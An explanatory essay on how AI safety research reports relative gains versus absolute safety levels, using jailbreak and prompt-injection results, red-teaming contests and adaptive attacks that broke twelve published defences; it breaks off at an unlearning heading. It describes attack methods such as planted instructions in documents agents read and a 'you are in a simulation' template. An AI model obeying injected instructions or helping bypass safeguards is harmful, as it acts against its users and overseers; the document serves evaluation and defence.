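# Relative Gains and Absolute Adequacy in AI Safety Research

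## What a relative result says and what it leaves out

Much AI safety research is experimental. Researchers propose a way to make a language model harder to misuse, measure how often the protected model still fails, and compare that rate with the rates for earlier methods. A typical finding is that the new method halves the failure rate. Many papers report only this relative improvement, but someone deciding whether to release the model, or whether to let it read a company's email, also needs to know whether the remaining failure rate is low enough.

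Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that make the model act against its user's wishes. The danger has grown with AI agents, which browse, send messages and run programs on a person's behalf. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags suspect ones. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI security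 research, uses "safeguards" to mean all such protections around a model, from refusal training to filters and monitors.

### Method, baseline, benchmark, metric

A machine-learning paper usually compares the method its authors propose with a baseline, which is an earlier method, an undefended model or a previous release. The authors test both on a benchmark, which is a shared set of test items, and use a metric to turn the outcomes into a number. In work on jailbreaks and prompt injection, the metric is most often the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, on which the attacker succeeds. Counting attempts can give a very different number from counting goals for the same model, so it matters which one the authors counted.

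HarmBench is a widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 400 harmful requests, on subjects that include cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, and a second program, a classifier, judges whether each reply is safe. The catalogue entry Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* covers replies from 81 models, which the Stanford group collected by putting each request to the model directly. The original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. Two papers could therefore both report "attack success on HarmBench" for tests of quite different severity.

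Comparison became the standard form in large part because a score is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 6% depends on the requests, the attacks and the judge as well as the model, and there is no natural unit for a test's difficulty. If researchers run two methods on the same test, its difficulty affects both, and they can at least claim that one did better than the other. Safety researchers also inherited the practice from machine learning, along with its tools. In the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had the speech-recognition groups it funded work on shared recordings under common scoring. Tables comparing error rates on a shared test have since become the usual evidence of progress in machine learning.

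A relative result is a finding stated as a difference from a baseline or a ratio to it, such as "halves the attack success rate". An absolute bar is a level of performance that a system must reach for a stated use, fixed without reference to rival methods. A plain level, such as a 6% attack success rate, becomes useful for a decision only when someone has settled, in a safety case, what the use requires. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For jailbreaks, the bar can hardly be zero, so someone has to choose an acceptable rate. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes standard benchmarks, quotes a forthcoming international standard which states that developers can reduce jailbreaks but never prevent them completely.

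### Ratio, difference and level

Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 6% of attempts. A paper can report this as a ratio (a tenfold cut), a difference (54 percentage points) or what remains (6 successes in every 100 attempts). All three are true of the same experiment, but with a different starting rate, the same tenfold cut would give a different percentage-point drop and leave a different success rate.

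| Before | After | Ratio | Difference | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 10-fold | 54 points | 6 in 100 |
| 94% | 40% | 2.35-fold | 54 points | 40 in 100 |
| 0.6% | 0.06% | 10-fold | 0.54 points | 6 in 10,000 |

A tenfold reduction in attack success can leave 6 successful attacks in 100 or 6 in 10,000, and a reduction of 54 percentage points can leave a model that fails two times in five. The ratio also depends on which outcome the authors count. When attack success falls tenfold, from 60% to 6%, the share of attacks that the model resists rises only 2.35-fold, from 40% to 94%, so authors who want to report a large number have a reason to count the successful attacks.

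None of this makes it dishonest to report a tenfold cut, since the results table will normally contain both the 60% and the 6%. The problem arises when an abstract or headline gives only the ratio. The press release title *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) doesn't show whether the weakest model was very easy to break or merely less secure than a superb rival. The announcement itself is much more informative. FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. A buyer or a regulator can use "under $300" without knowing how any competitor did, whereas the gap would still be hundredfold if the cheapest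 break had cost $3 million.

FAR.AI launched the ranking together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already run in production. The standard does more than rank developers, since a developer can fall below it, but it is not an absolute bar because its level depends on what competitors do.

### Metrics that drop the level

In the examples so far the level exists and someone has left it out of the headline. Some metrics remove it by construction.

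MLCommons defines one relative measure, the Resilience Gap, in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. Testers measure how safely a system responds to ordinary harmful prompts, then apply a standard set of jailbreak techniques, such as role-play and encoded text, and score the replies with the same automatic judge. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the two scores. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, the average safety score fell under attack by 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and by 25.27 points for five models that also accept images.

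A system that drops from 99% safe responses to 79% under attack has a gap of 20 points, and so does a system that drops from 60% to 40%. A third system that drops from 30% to 28% has a gap of only 2 points. This metric ranks it as the most resilient of the three, even though it is the least safe and nobody should deploy it. The gap is useful because it measures how much of a system's ordinary good behaviour an attack removes, and MLCommons has to compute both scores to get it. But the average fall of 19.81 points is compatible with almost any level of safety under attack.

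Most of the grades in AILuminate, MLCommons' main safety benchmark, are also relative. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that they compare a system with a reference built from the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). "Poor" means more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, "Fair" more than one and a half times as many, "Good" between half and one and a half times as many, and "Very Good" less than half as many. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, which is fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

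Suppose the reference violates the rules on 2% of prompts and a chatbot does so on 0.9%, which earns the chatbot a grade of "Very Good". If better small models come out and the reference improves to 0.5%, the same chatbot drops to "Fair" even though none of its responses have changed. Such a grade is useful to a buyer comparing this year's products, but not to a hospital that needs to know how often the chatbot will break the rules. MLCommons warns that a good grade indicates risk no higher than that of the reference, not freedom from risk.

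The metric known as "performance gap recovered" removes the level more thoroughly. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2023 to study weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one. The set-up is a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise systems more able than themselves. The metric needs three accuracies: that of the weak supervisor (W), that of the strong model after it has learned from the supervisor (S), and that of the same strong model after training on correct answers, which serves as the ceiling (C). The performance gap recovered is

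(S − W) / (C − W).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 84%, the student has recovered 24 of 30 points, or 80%. A student that scores 18% with a supervisor at 10% and a ceiling of 20% has also recovered 80%, though it gets more than four in five questions wrong. The formula is also very sensitive when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score. If they are one point apart, a half-point change in the student's accuracy changes the result by 50 percentage points. The measure is reasonable for comparing training methods within one experiment, but it should be reported with the student's accuracy when it is used as evidence that the student can be trusted.

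Policy debates use a similar relative measure called marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. If the existing risk is large, the total risk is large even when the marginal risk is small.

### What 0.3% means to someone who keeps trying

Gray Swan is a Pittsburgh company that stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. It also runs the Arena, a public platform where people compete for prize money by trying to make AI models break their rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red-teaming Arena contest*. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The company publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026 ranked 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with breaks on 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was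 the easiest, at 11.4%.

That is a 38-fold gap, or between 32-fold and 46-fold, since 0.3% is rounded. This large relative difference is a good reason to prefer one model to the other. Whether GPT-6.1 Terra is safe enough for a given purpose is a separate question that depends heavily on how often an attacker can try.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

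1 − (1 − p)^k.

At 0.3%, 333 attempts succeed at least once with probability of about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of a break | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 | 1,533 |
| 11.4% | 6 | 39 |

The 38-fold gap corresponds roughly to the difference between 6 attempts and 231 in this table. That difference may decide whether an attacker with ten minutes succeeds, but it may not matter at all to one with a script and a week.

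But the formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. One reason to doubt this is that some harmful goals are harder to reach than others. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the formula against data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. It held for each individual prompt but generally not for the average over prompts. The average success rate climbed more slowly than the formula predicts because a small share of prompts had tiny success rates and took very many attempts to succeed.

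Suppose a model faces ten harmful goals. Attempts succeed 3% of the time on one goal and never on the other nine, so the average success rate is 0.3%. After 333 attempts at every goal, an attacker will have reached one goal in ten, while the formula gives 63%. Variation between goals can only make the average chance of success lower than the formula's figure. But an attacker who would accept any of the ten goals and has found the weak one is almost certain to succeed within 333 attempts at it.

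The attackers differ too. The tracker lists 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 achieved a break, and 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. It is unclear which contests these totals cover. Gray Swan places them beneath the November contest, but they cover 26 models and the contest ranks only 24. They cannot cover all 19 contests since September 2024, because those included 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and 5.7 million messages are too few for that many conversations. They may describe the November contest with two unranked models, or some other subset, so it would be unwise to combine them with the 0.3%.

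These figures average about 1,260 attempts per participant. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8% chance of succeeding, someone who made that many would have practically no chance of failing every time, yet 74% of participants broke nothing.

This doesn't quite refute independence. The same totals could arise with every message equally likely to work if, say, three-quarters of the participants sent a handful of messages and gave up while a few hundred sent thousands each. The counts therefore can't distinguish unequal skill from unequal persistence. A simpler problem is that Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, although several messages in one conversation can be steps in a single attack rather than separate draws.

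Better evidence comes from an earlier Gray Swan contest on prompt injection, in which 464 people made some 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time, whereas the contest-wide success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5%. An attack that has already worked on such a model is therefore far more likely to succeed than the overall rate suggests. Skill was also concentrated, with one participant responsible for every attack that used the most successful template. That template told the model that it was inside a simulation, and with minor changes it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

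The 63% figure is therefore not a forecast for any particular attacker. It is probably too high for a novice who repeats weak ideas and far too low for someone who already has a working template. A level means little without a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what access they have and how much they can spend.

A relative result also means little without its denominator. In the same contest, attackers succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold gap. But they achieved 13 of 37 goals against Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap of less than threefold. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, published by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, reports on an earlier contest in which about 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded. That is 3.4% of attempts, yet attackers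 broke every model on all 44 target behaviours. When the organisers replayed the best attacks, most models failed on nearly all behaviours within ten tries.

Even an absolute rate with a clear denominator depends on the conditions of the test. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployment. Contestants could see the whole conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker seldom can, and the organisers had asked for vendors' extra filters to be turned off. But the researchers also point out that an agent may process thousands of outside documents a day, so even a low rate can mean regular successful attacks.

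### Shortfall and artefact

A relative result can mislead the person who relies on it in two quite different ways, and it helps to have names for them.

A shortfall is a real gain that still leaves the level of safety too low for the intended use. The defence that cuts attack success from 60% to 6% may achieve that reduction against every attacker and still be inadequate for some uses. A 6% success rate might be tolerable in a shop's chatbot that should not discuss competitors, but it would be intolerable in a model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent, because even one success may be too many.

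An artefact is a measured gain that appears only because the shared test was weak. Suppose the 60% and the 6% both came from a fixed list of known attack prompts, and the new defence has only learned to recognise the wording on the list. An attacker who rephrases the prompts still gets through 60% of the time, even though the comparison was fair in the sense that both systems were given the same test.

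The prompt-injection contest shows how much a result can depend on the choice of attacks. The organisers took attacks that had broken one model and tried them on the others. The attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, so a researcher who had only those attacks would have reported a perfect defence. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A test built from attacks on weak models can distinguish between weak models, but it provides almost no information about strong ones.

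The choice of attacker matters as much. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared human attackers, who could converse with the model over several turns, with automated attacks on HarmBench. The humans' success rates were between 19% and 65% higher, and they also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning. The models are old by now, but the lesson about testing still applies. NIST, the US standards institute, argues that security evaluations must keep changing because real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. Researchers have broken many published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence under test.

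A shortfall and an artefact need different remedies. Reporting the absolute level, such as 6%, exposes a shortfall because readers can compare it with what the use demands. It does not expose an artefact, because the 6% is itself wrong and only a stronger test will reveal that. A second tenfold cut would bring a system with a shortfall to 0.6%, which may be enough, but if the test is weak, the same measured cut may not improve the system at all.

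In real cases, a weak test can exaggerate a gain that is genuine but still too small. A better attack might raise the attacker's success rate from 60% to 70% against the baseline and from 6% to 35% against the new method. The new method then halves the success rate, where the weaker attack had shown a tenfold reduction. Halving it is very likely not enough, because the attacker still succeeds about a third of the time.

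### Small gains and missing pass marks

A small relative gain can also be enough to meet an absolute standard. MLCommons' one fixed grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% of responses to be violating. A developer who reduces the rate from 0.11% to 0.09% has cut it by less than a fifth, which would look small in a table of rival methods, but the system now passes. The defence that went from 60% to 6% achieved a tenfold cut and is still at sixty times the limit. If a use has a threshold, what counts is whether the system meets it, so a modest improvement that achieves this can be worth more than a much larger one that leaves the system well short.

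On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a composite of five evaluations that reward a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones. If the evaluations rewarded only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. The company combines the two rates in a mean that gives more weight to refusals.

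A model's score on the index does not depend on its rivals, but a composite score can still obscure the model's absolute performance. Suppose a composite is a weighted arithmetic average that counts refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 86. A model that refuses 90% and answers 78% would also score 86, although it complies with ten times as many harmful requests. Artificial Analysis says the index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose the most appropriate models for their use cases. Its introduction to the index names no pass mark, so a buyer can learn from the ranking which model scores best, but not whether that model is good enough for the job.

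## Jailbreak and prompt-injection defences

Researchers often test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by replaying a fixed list of prompts that worked on an earlier model, or by running a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took the more laborious approach of adapting their attacks to each defence. The team, with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 recent defences, most of which had published attack success rates near zero. Their attacks broke all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

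### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

The defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective instruction that an optimiser has tuned against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that block whatever looks unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags it, because the instruction probably came from the material the agent was reading.

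For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they expected to work best. All the attacks repeat a loop of proposing candidates, scoring the system's responses and revising the most promising candidates. In the search attack, one language model writes the variants and another grades them, for up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning attack, training updates the attacking model to favour attempts that score well. The gradient attack, which the team used only on RPO, uses the target model's internals to choose which words to change. The remaining attacks came from people, more than 500 of whom entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

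| Defence | Approach | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 4% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 23% | 76%, then 95% |

The team ran two adaptive attacks on MELON. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON's design and 95% of the time when the attacker knew all of it. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and in every case against StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel, and the model then performed the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

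Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences. The benchmarks, attacks and underlying models differ between defences. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching achieved the low rates in the table while protecting MetaSecAlign, a model already hardened against injection, whereas PIGuard was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON was protecting Llama 3.3 70B. The search attack's results also vary a good deal between runs, and the team ran it once per scenario.

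The team left out defences in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. In most of the chosen scenarios, injected text could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. However, these designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

A strong attack can also make a defence look worse than it is. The reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving a real break, so the researchers checked every attack by hand.

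In the human contest, entrants beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people may have tried each scenario while the search had a single run. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

The contest's success rates per submission are a poor measure of how well the defences worked. With MELON in place, 0.4% of submissions against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. People still broke MELON despite this roughly 28-fold reduction. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), but Spotlighting probably did not help the attackers. The organisers rewarded the shortest working attack, so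 entrants had a reason to keep resubmitting shortened versions of attacks that already worked, and each one that succeeded raised the rate.

### What a pass mark would have let through

The most useful comparison in the study tests the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without each defence. The researchers ran the same fixed attack and the same search each time, using 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

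| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard perform perfectly against the fixed attack. Under the search, MELON's advantage over no defence shrinks to 11 points, so most of its advantage in the fixed test was an artefact. PIGuard keeps an advantage of 29 points, which is probably real, but its protection is still inadequate by almost any standard, and the amount of work the agent completes falls by nearly half. With Spotlighting, the search failed in about one more scenario out of 80 than it did with no defence.

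GPT-5 Mini is the more worrying case. With no defence, it resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A buyer who required the fixed attack to succeed less than 1% of the time would have accepted the model with no defence or with any of the seven in the table, and could have mistakenly credited any of those defences with the result.

Most of the 12 defences were reported with near-zero attack success rates, which would meet almost any numerical threshold, so requiring an absolute number instead of a relative result would not have caught the problem. The results lacked a threat model, and without one even a 1% threshold gives little protection. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their search seldom needed much computing power.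 Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first break was 14 for Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 for PIGuard, and the median was at most 110 for every pairing of model and defence.

Researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers. In the 2010s they found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defences followed. Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, among others, broke such defences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who recount this history, think language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. One reason is that image researchers had inexpensive programs that broke defences more reliably than any person could. No program for language models is that good, and skilled people still often beat the automated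 attacks, so a convincing test costs much more.

### Whose refusals?

If an undefended model can score 0% on a test, a filter in front of it may get credit for refusals the model would have made anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a way to separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals without extra resources. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence instead of the model's reply, so they counted exact copies of that sentence as the filter's blocks and all other refusals as the model's.

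Researchers put WildGuard, a text filter, in front of two open models that accept both text and images, and sent 100 harmful prompts in each test. When the prompts arrived as disguised text, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of them and the models refused 34 to 44 of those that got through, so the filter's share of the prompts stopped was 41% to 45%. When the harmful text was inside an image, WildGuard never received it and its share was zero. When the researchers gave WildGuard the undisguised requests, it blocked 98 and its share rose to 99%. All of these tests would have the same description in an ordinary results table.

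A deployed filter wouldn't receive the plain request, because the attacker disguises it, but evaluators can supply it without noticing. Zhang and colleagues traced this error to a reference program that keeps only one version of each prompt and feeds it to every stage of the defence. They found the same problem in four other released test programs. The error can have a large effect on published numbers. ECSO, a defence that rechecks image prompts using captions, cut attack success by up to 63 points in tests. When the researchers gave ECSO only what an attacker would send, the cut was 3 points and not statistically significant.

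According to the paper, the filter's share of refusals does not measure safety. A system whose filter blocks nothing can still be safe if the model itself refuses. The share matters when someone moves the filter to another model. With harmful prompts in image form, InternVL3-8B refused 100 out of 100 when paired with a filter that reads images, and 91 when paired with WildGuard or a similar text-only filter. The image-reading filter made 99 of the 100 blocks, while the text-only filter made none, so all 91 refusals came from the model. Pixtral-12B refuses far less on its own. With that model, the image-reading filter cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while two text-only filters left it at 59% and 61%.

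### Tests that stop too soon

A test can also be weak because the attacker stops early. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark in which language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacking model reads each reply and changes its approach, for up to 15 rounds, while the defending model treats every round as a new conversation. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

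Some of that rise would have come from repetition alone. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would produce at least one success 14% of the time, which is near the middle of the observed range. These rates show that a one-round test is much too short, but they don't show how much the attackers gained by learning from the replies.

The results also depended on the choice of attacker. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone, so testing with even the best one might have missed more than half.

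Weak tests may not even put methods in the right order, which is the usual defence of them. Over the whole benchmark, Jain and colleagues could not separate Claude Opus 4.6, at 8.3%, from GPT-5.4, at 11.1%. Yet in one scenario attackers beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. Both figures come from few trials, but their 95% confidence intervals (36% to 80% and 1% to 30%) do not overlap. Agreement between scenarios about which model was safest was 0.21, where 1 means that every scenario gives the same ranking. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco, also found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked leading commercial models differently. Even a buyer who wants only the better of two products therefore needs to know which attacks the ranking came from.

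### From ten minutes to seven hours

Some safeguards have also improved against strong attackers. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks in leading systems. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

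This gain is much harder to dismiss as an artefact, because the testers adapted to each system and kept going until they succeeded. However, the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the forbidden answers it extracted with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The fortyfold figure comes from only two systems and one team, and Xander Davies, who works on the tests, calls time "a pretty rough metric". In the 10-minute case the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, whereas the seven-hour case required a new one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time spent inventing the public attack, which probably exaggerates the difference between the two systems. On the other hand, Davies says his team's methods grow more sophisticated as defences improve, so the later system may have faced a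 better attacker.

The 10-minute result also shows that once someone publishes a jailbreak, a defence that took the first attacker seven hours to break may take the next one a few minutes, unless the developer learns of the jailbreak and fixes the flaw.

Whether seven hours is enough depends on the threat model. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, and a safeguard that stops novices is valuable if they are the main worry. But a well-funded group with one expert could develop the attack in a single working day.

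The protection is also narrow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across developers, times for recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Anyone can cheaply and permanently remove the safeguards of an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.

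The UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models were hardly more robust, and attributed progress in defences mostly to how much effort developers put in. Effort has also gone into attacks. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may no longer be the right measure of how difficult an attack is.

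Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 show how much a security assessment can depend on who does the testing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's team found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. Yet the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The results need not conflict, since OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks by the time of release and the two teams may have differed in skill and access. But either result alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how secure the model was.

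GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in September 2026. OpenAI says it refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell almost fivefold, a large relative gain, but about one request in 12 still got through. These tests cover only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI adds further filters in its products.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a larger relative gain against prompt injection on OpenAI's automated tests than on attacks from Gray Swan's contests. On the automated tests, the share of queries on which the model resisted injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold cut in failures. On 1,810 attacks from the contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5%, a threefold cut.

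The gap is probably partly because one rate is per query and the other is per 15 attempts. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red's evaluations for the internal test, so some of the 18-fold gain may reflect familiarity with that style of attack. OpenAI guards against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it kept out of training. Gray Swan's attacks come from outside OpenAI, but they are also a fixed collection from earlier in the year, so someone attacking Astra directly could well succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

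The search for universal jailbreaks in Astra also had mixed results. Four private firms, which got more feedback from the safeguards than ordinary users do, found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 A100-class GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

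### Counting the attacker's computation

If the aim is to make attacks take more effort, it would help to measure that effort directly. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) borrows the idea of a work factor from classical computer security, meaning the computation an adversary needs to break a system. The paper points out that a model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails only on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts.

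Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) takes about

2 × N × L

operations. A step that also computes gradients costs about twice as much again. Adding up the work done by the target model, any model that helps the attacker and the program that judges the replies gives the cost of one attempt. The researchers then allow between one and ten attempts per harmful request, and plot the average computation spent against the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. The point where that share reaches 50% gives a single figure for comparing models.

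The number of computing operations an attack needs can be converted into hours or dollars, which a test score cannot, and it puts very different attacks on one scale. It also distinguishes models with similar attack success rates. Stock jailbreak templates succeeded within ten attempts on 99% of requests to the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models and 94% to the larger, but reaching a 50% success rate took 8.2 trillion operations for the smaller model and 22.8 trillion for the larger.

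Under a gradient attack, the difference between the same two models was 20-fold, from 20 trillion operations to 400 trillion. Most of that difference comes from model size rather than resistance. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much compute, and the extra steps the attacker needed account for only a factor of about 1.4. Someone attacking a downloaded model does have to supply all the extra compute, but the amount required would also rise if a developer made the model bigger and no safer.

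Whether training appears to have made a model safer depends on the baseline. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of training. With the jailbreak templates, the raw model complied with every request. Compliance fell to 50% after a first round of training on example answers, then rose to 90% after two further rounds. The final version is safer than the raw model but much less safe than the version after the first round.

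Whether special safety training makes Qwen3-4B more resistant depends on the attack. The training lowered the success rate of an attack that rewrites its prompts from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of a gradient attack rose from 36% to 67%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the failures Nasr and colleagues exposed stem from incomplete accounting of the resources attacks need. That seems at best half right. The fixed attacks on AgentDojo needed few resources, but so did many of the successful ones, which often took only a few dozen queries. Measuring the fixed attack's resources correctly would not have revealed that a different attack with similar resources would work.

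The same caution applies to the new measure. The researchers record the cost as infinite when an attack fails to reach 50% within ten steps of 128 candidates each. The original version of the gradient attack, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each, 200 times as many in total.

The attacks also take very little computing time in absolute terms. A full gradient run on 200 harmful requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics card, or between one and three minutes per request. The two faster attacks took between 9 and 18 seconds per request. Even after a 20-fold increase in computing time, an attack on these models takes only a few minutes per request.

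## Unlearning dangerous or private knowledge

Most safety methods have no perfect result to measure against, so researchers compare them with one another. Unlearning does have one, at least in principle, because a developer who wants a model to forget a set of medical records or a collection of papers on dangerous viruses could retrain the model without them. The retrained model shows what complete forgetting looks like, so researchers can measure how far an unlearned model is from it without comparing it to other methods.

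Few developers can afford this check. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, which is why people want unlearning.

### Forgetting and keeping quiet

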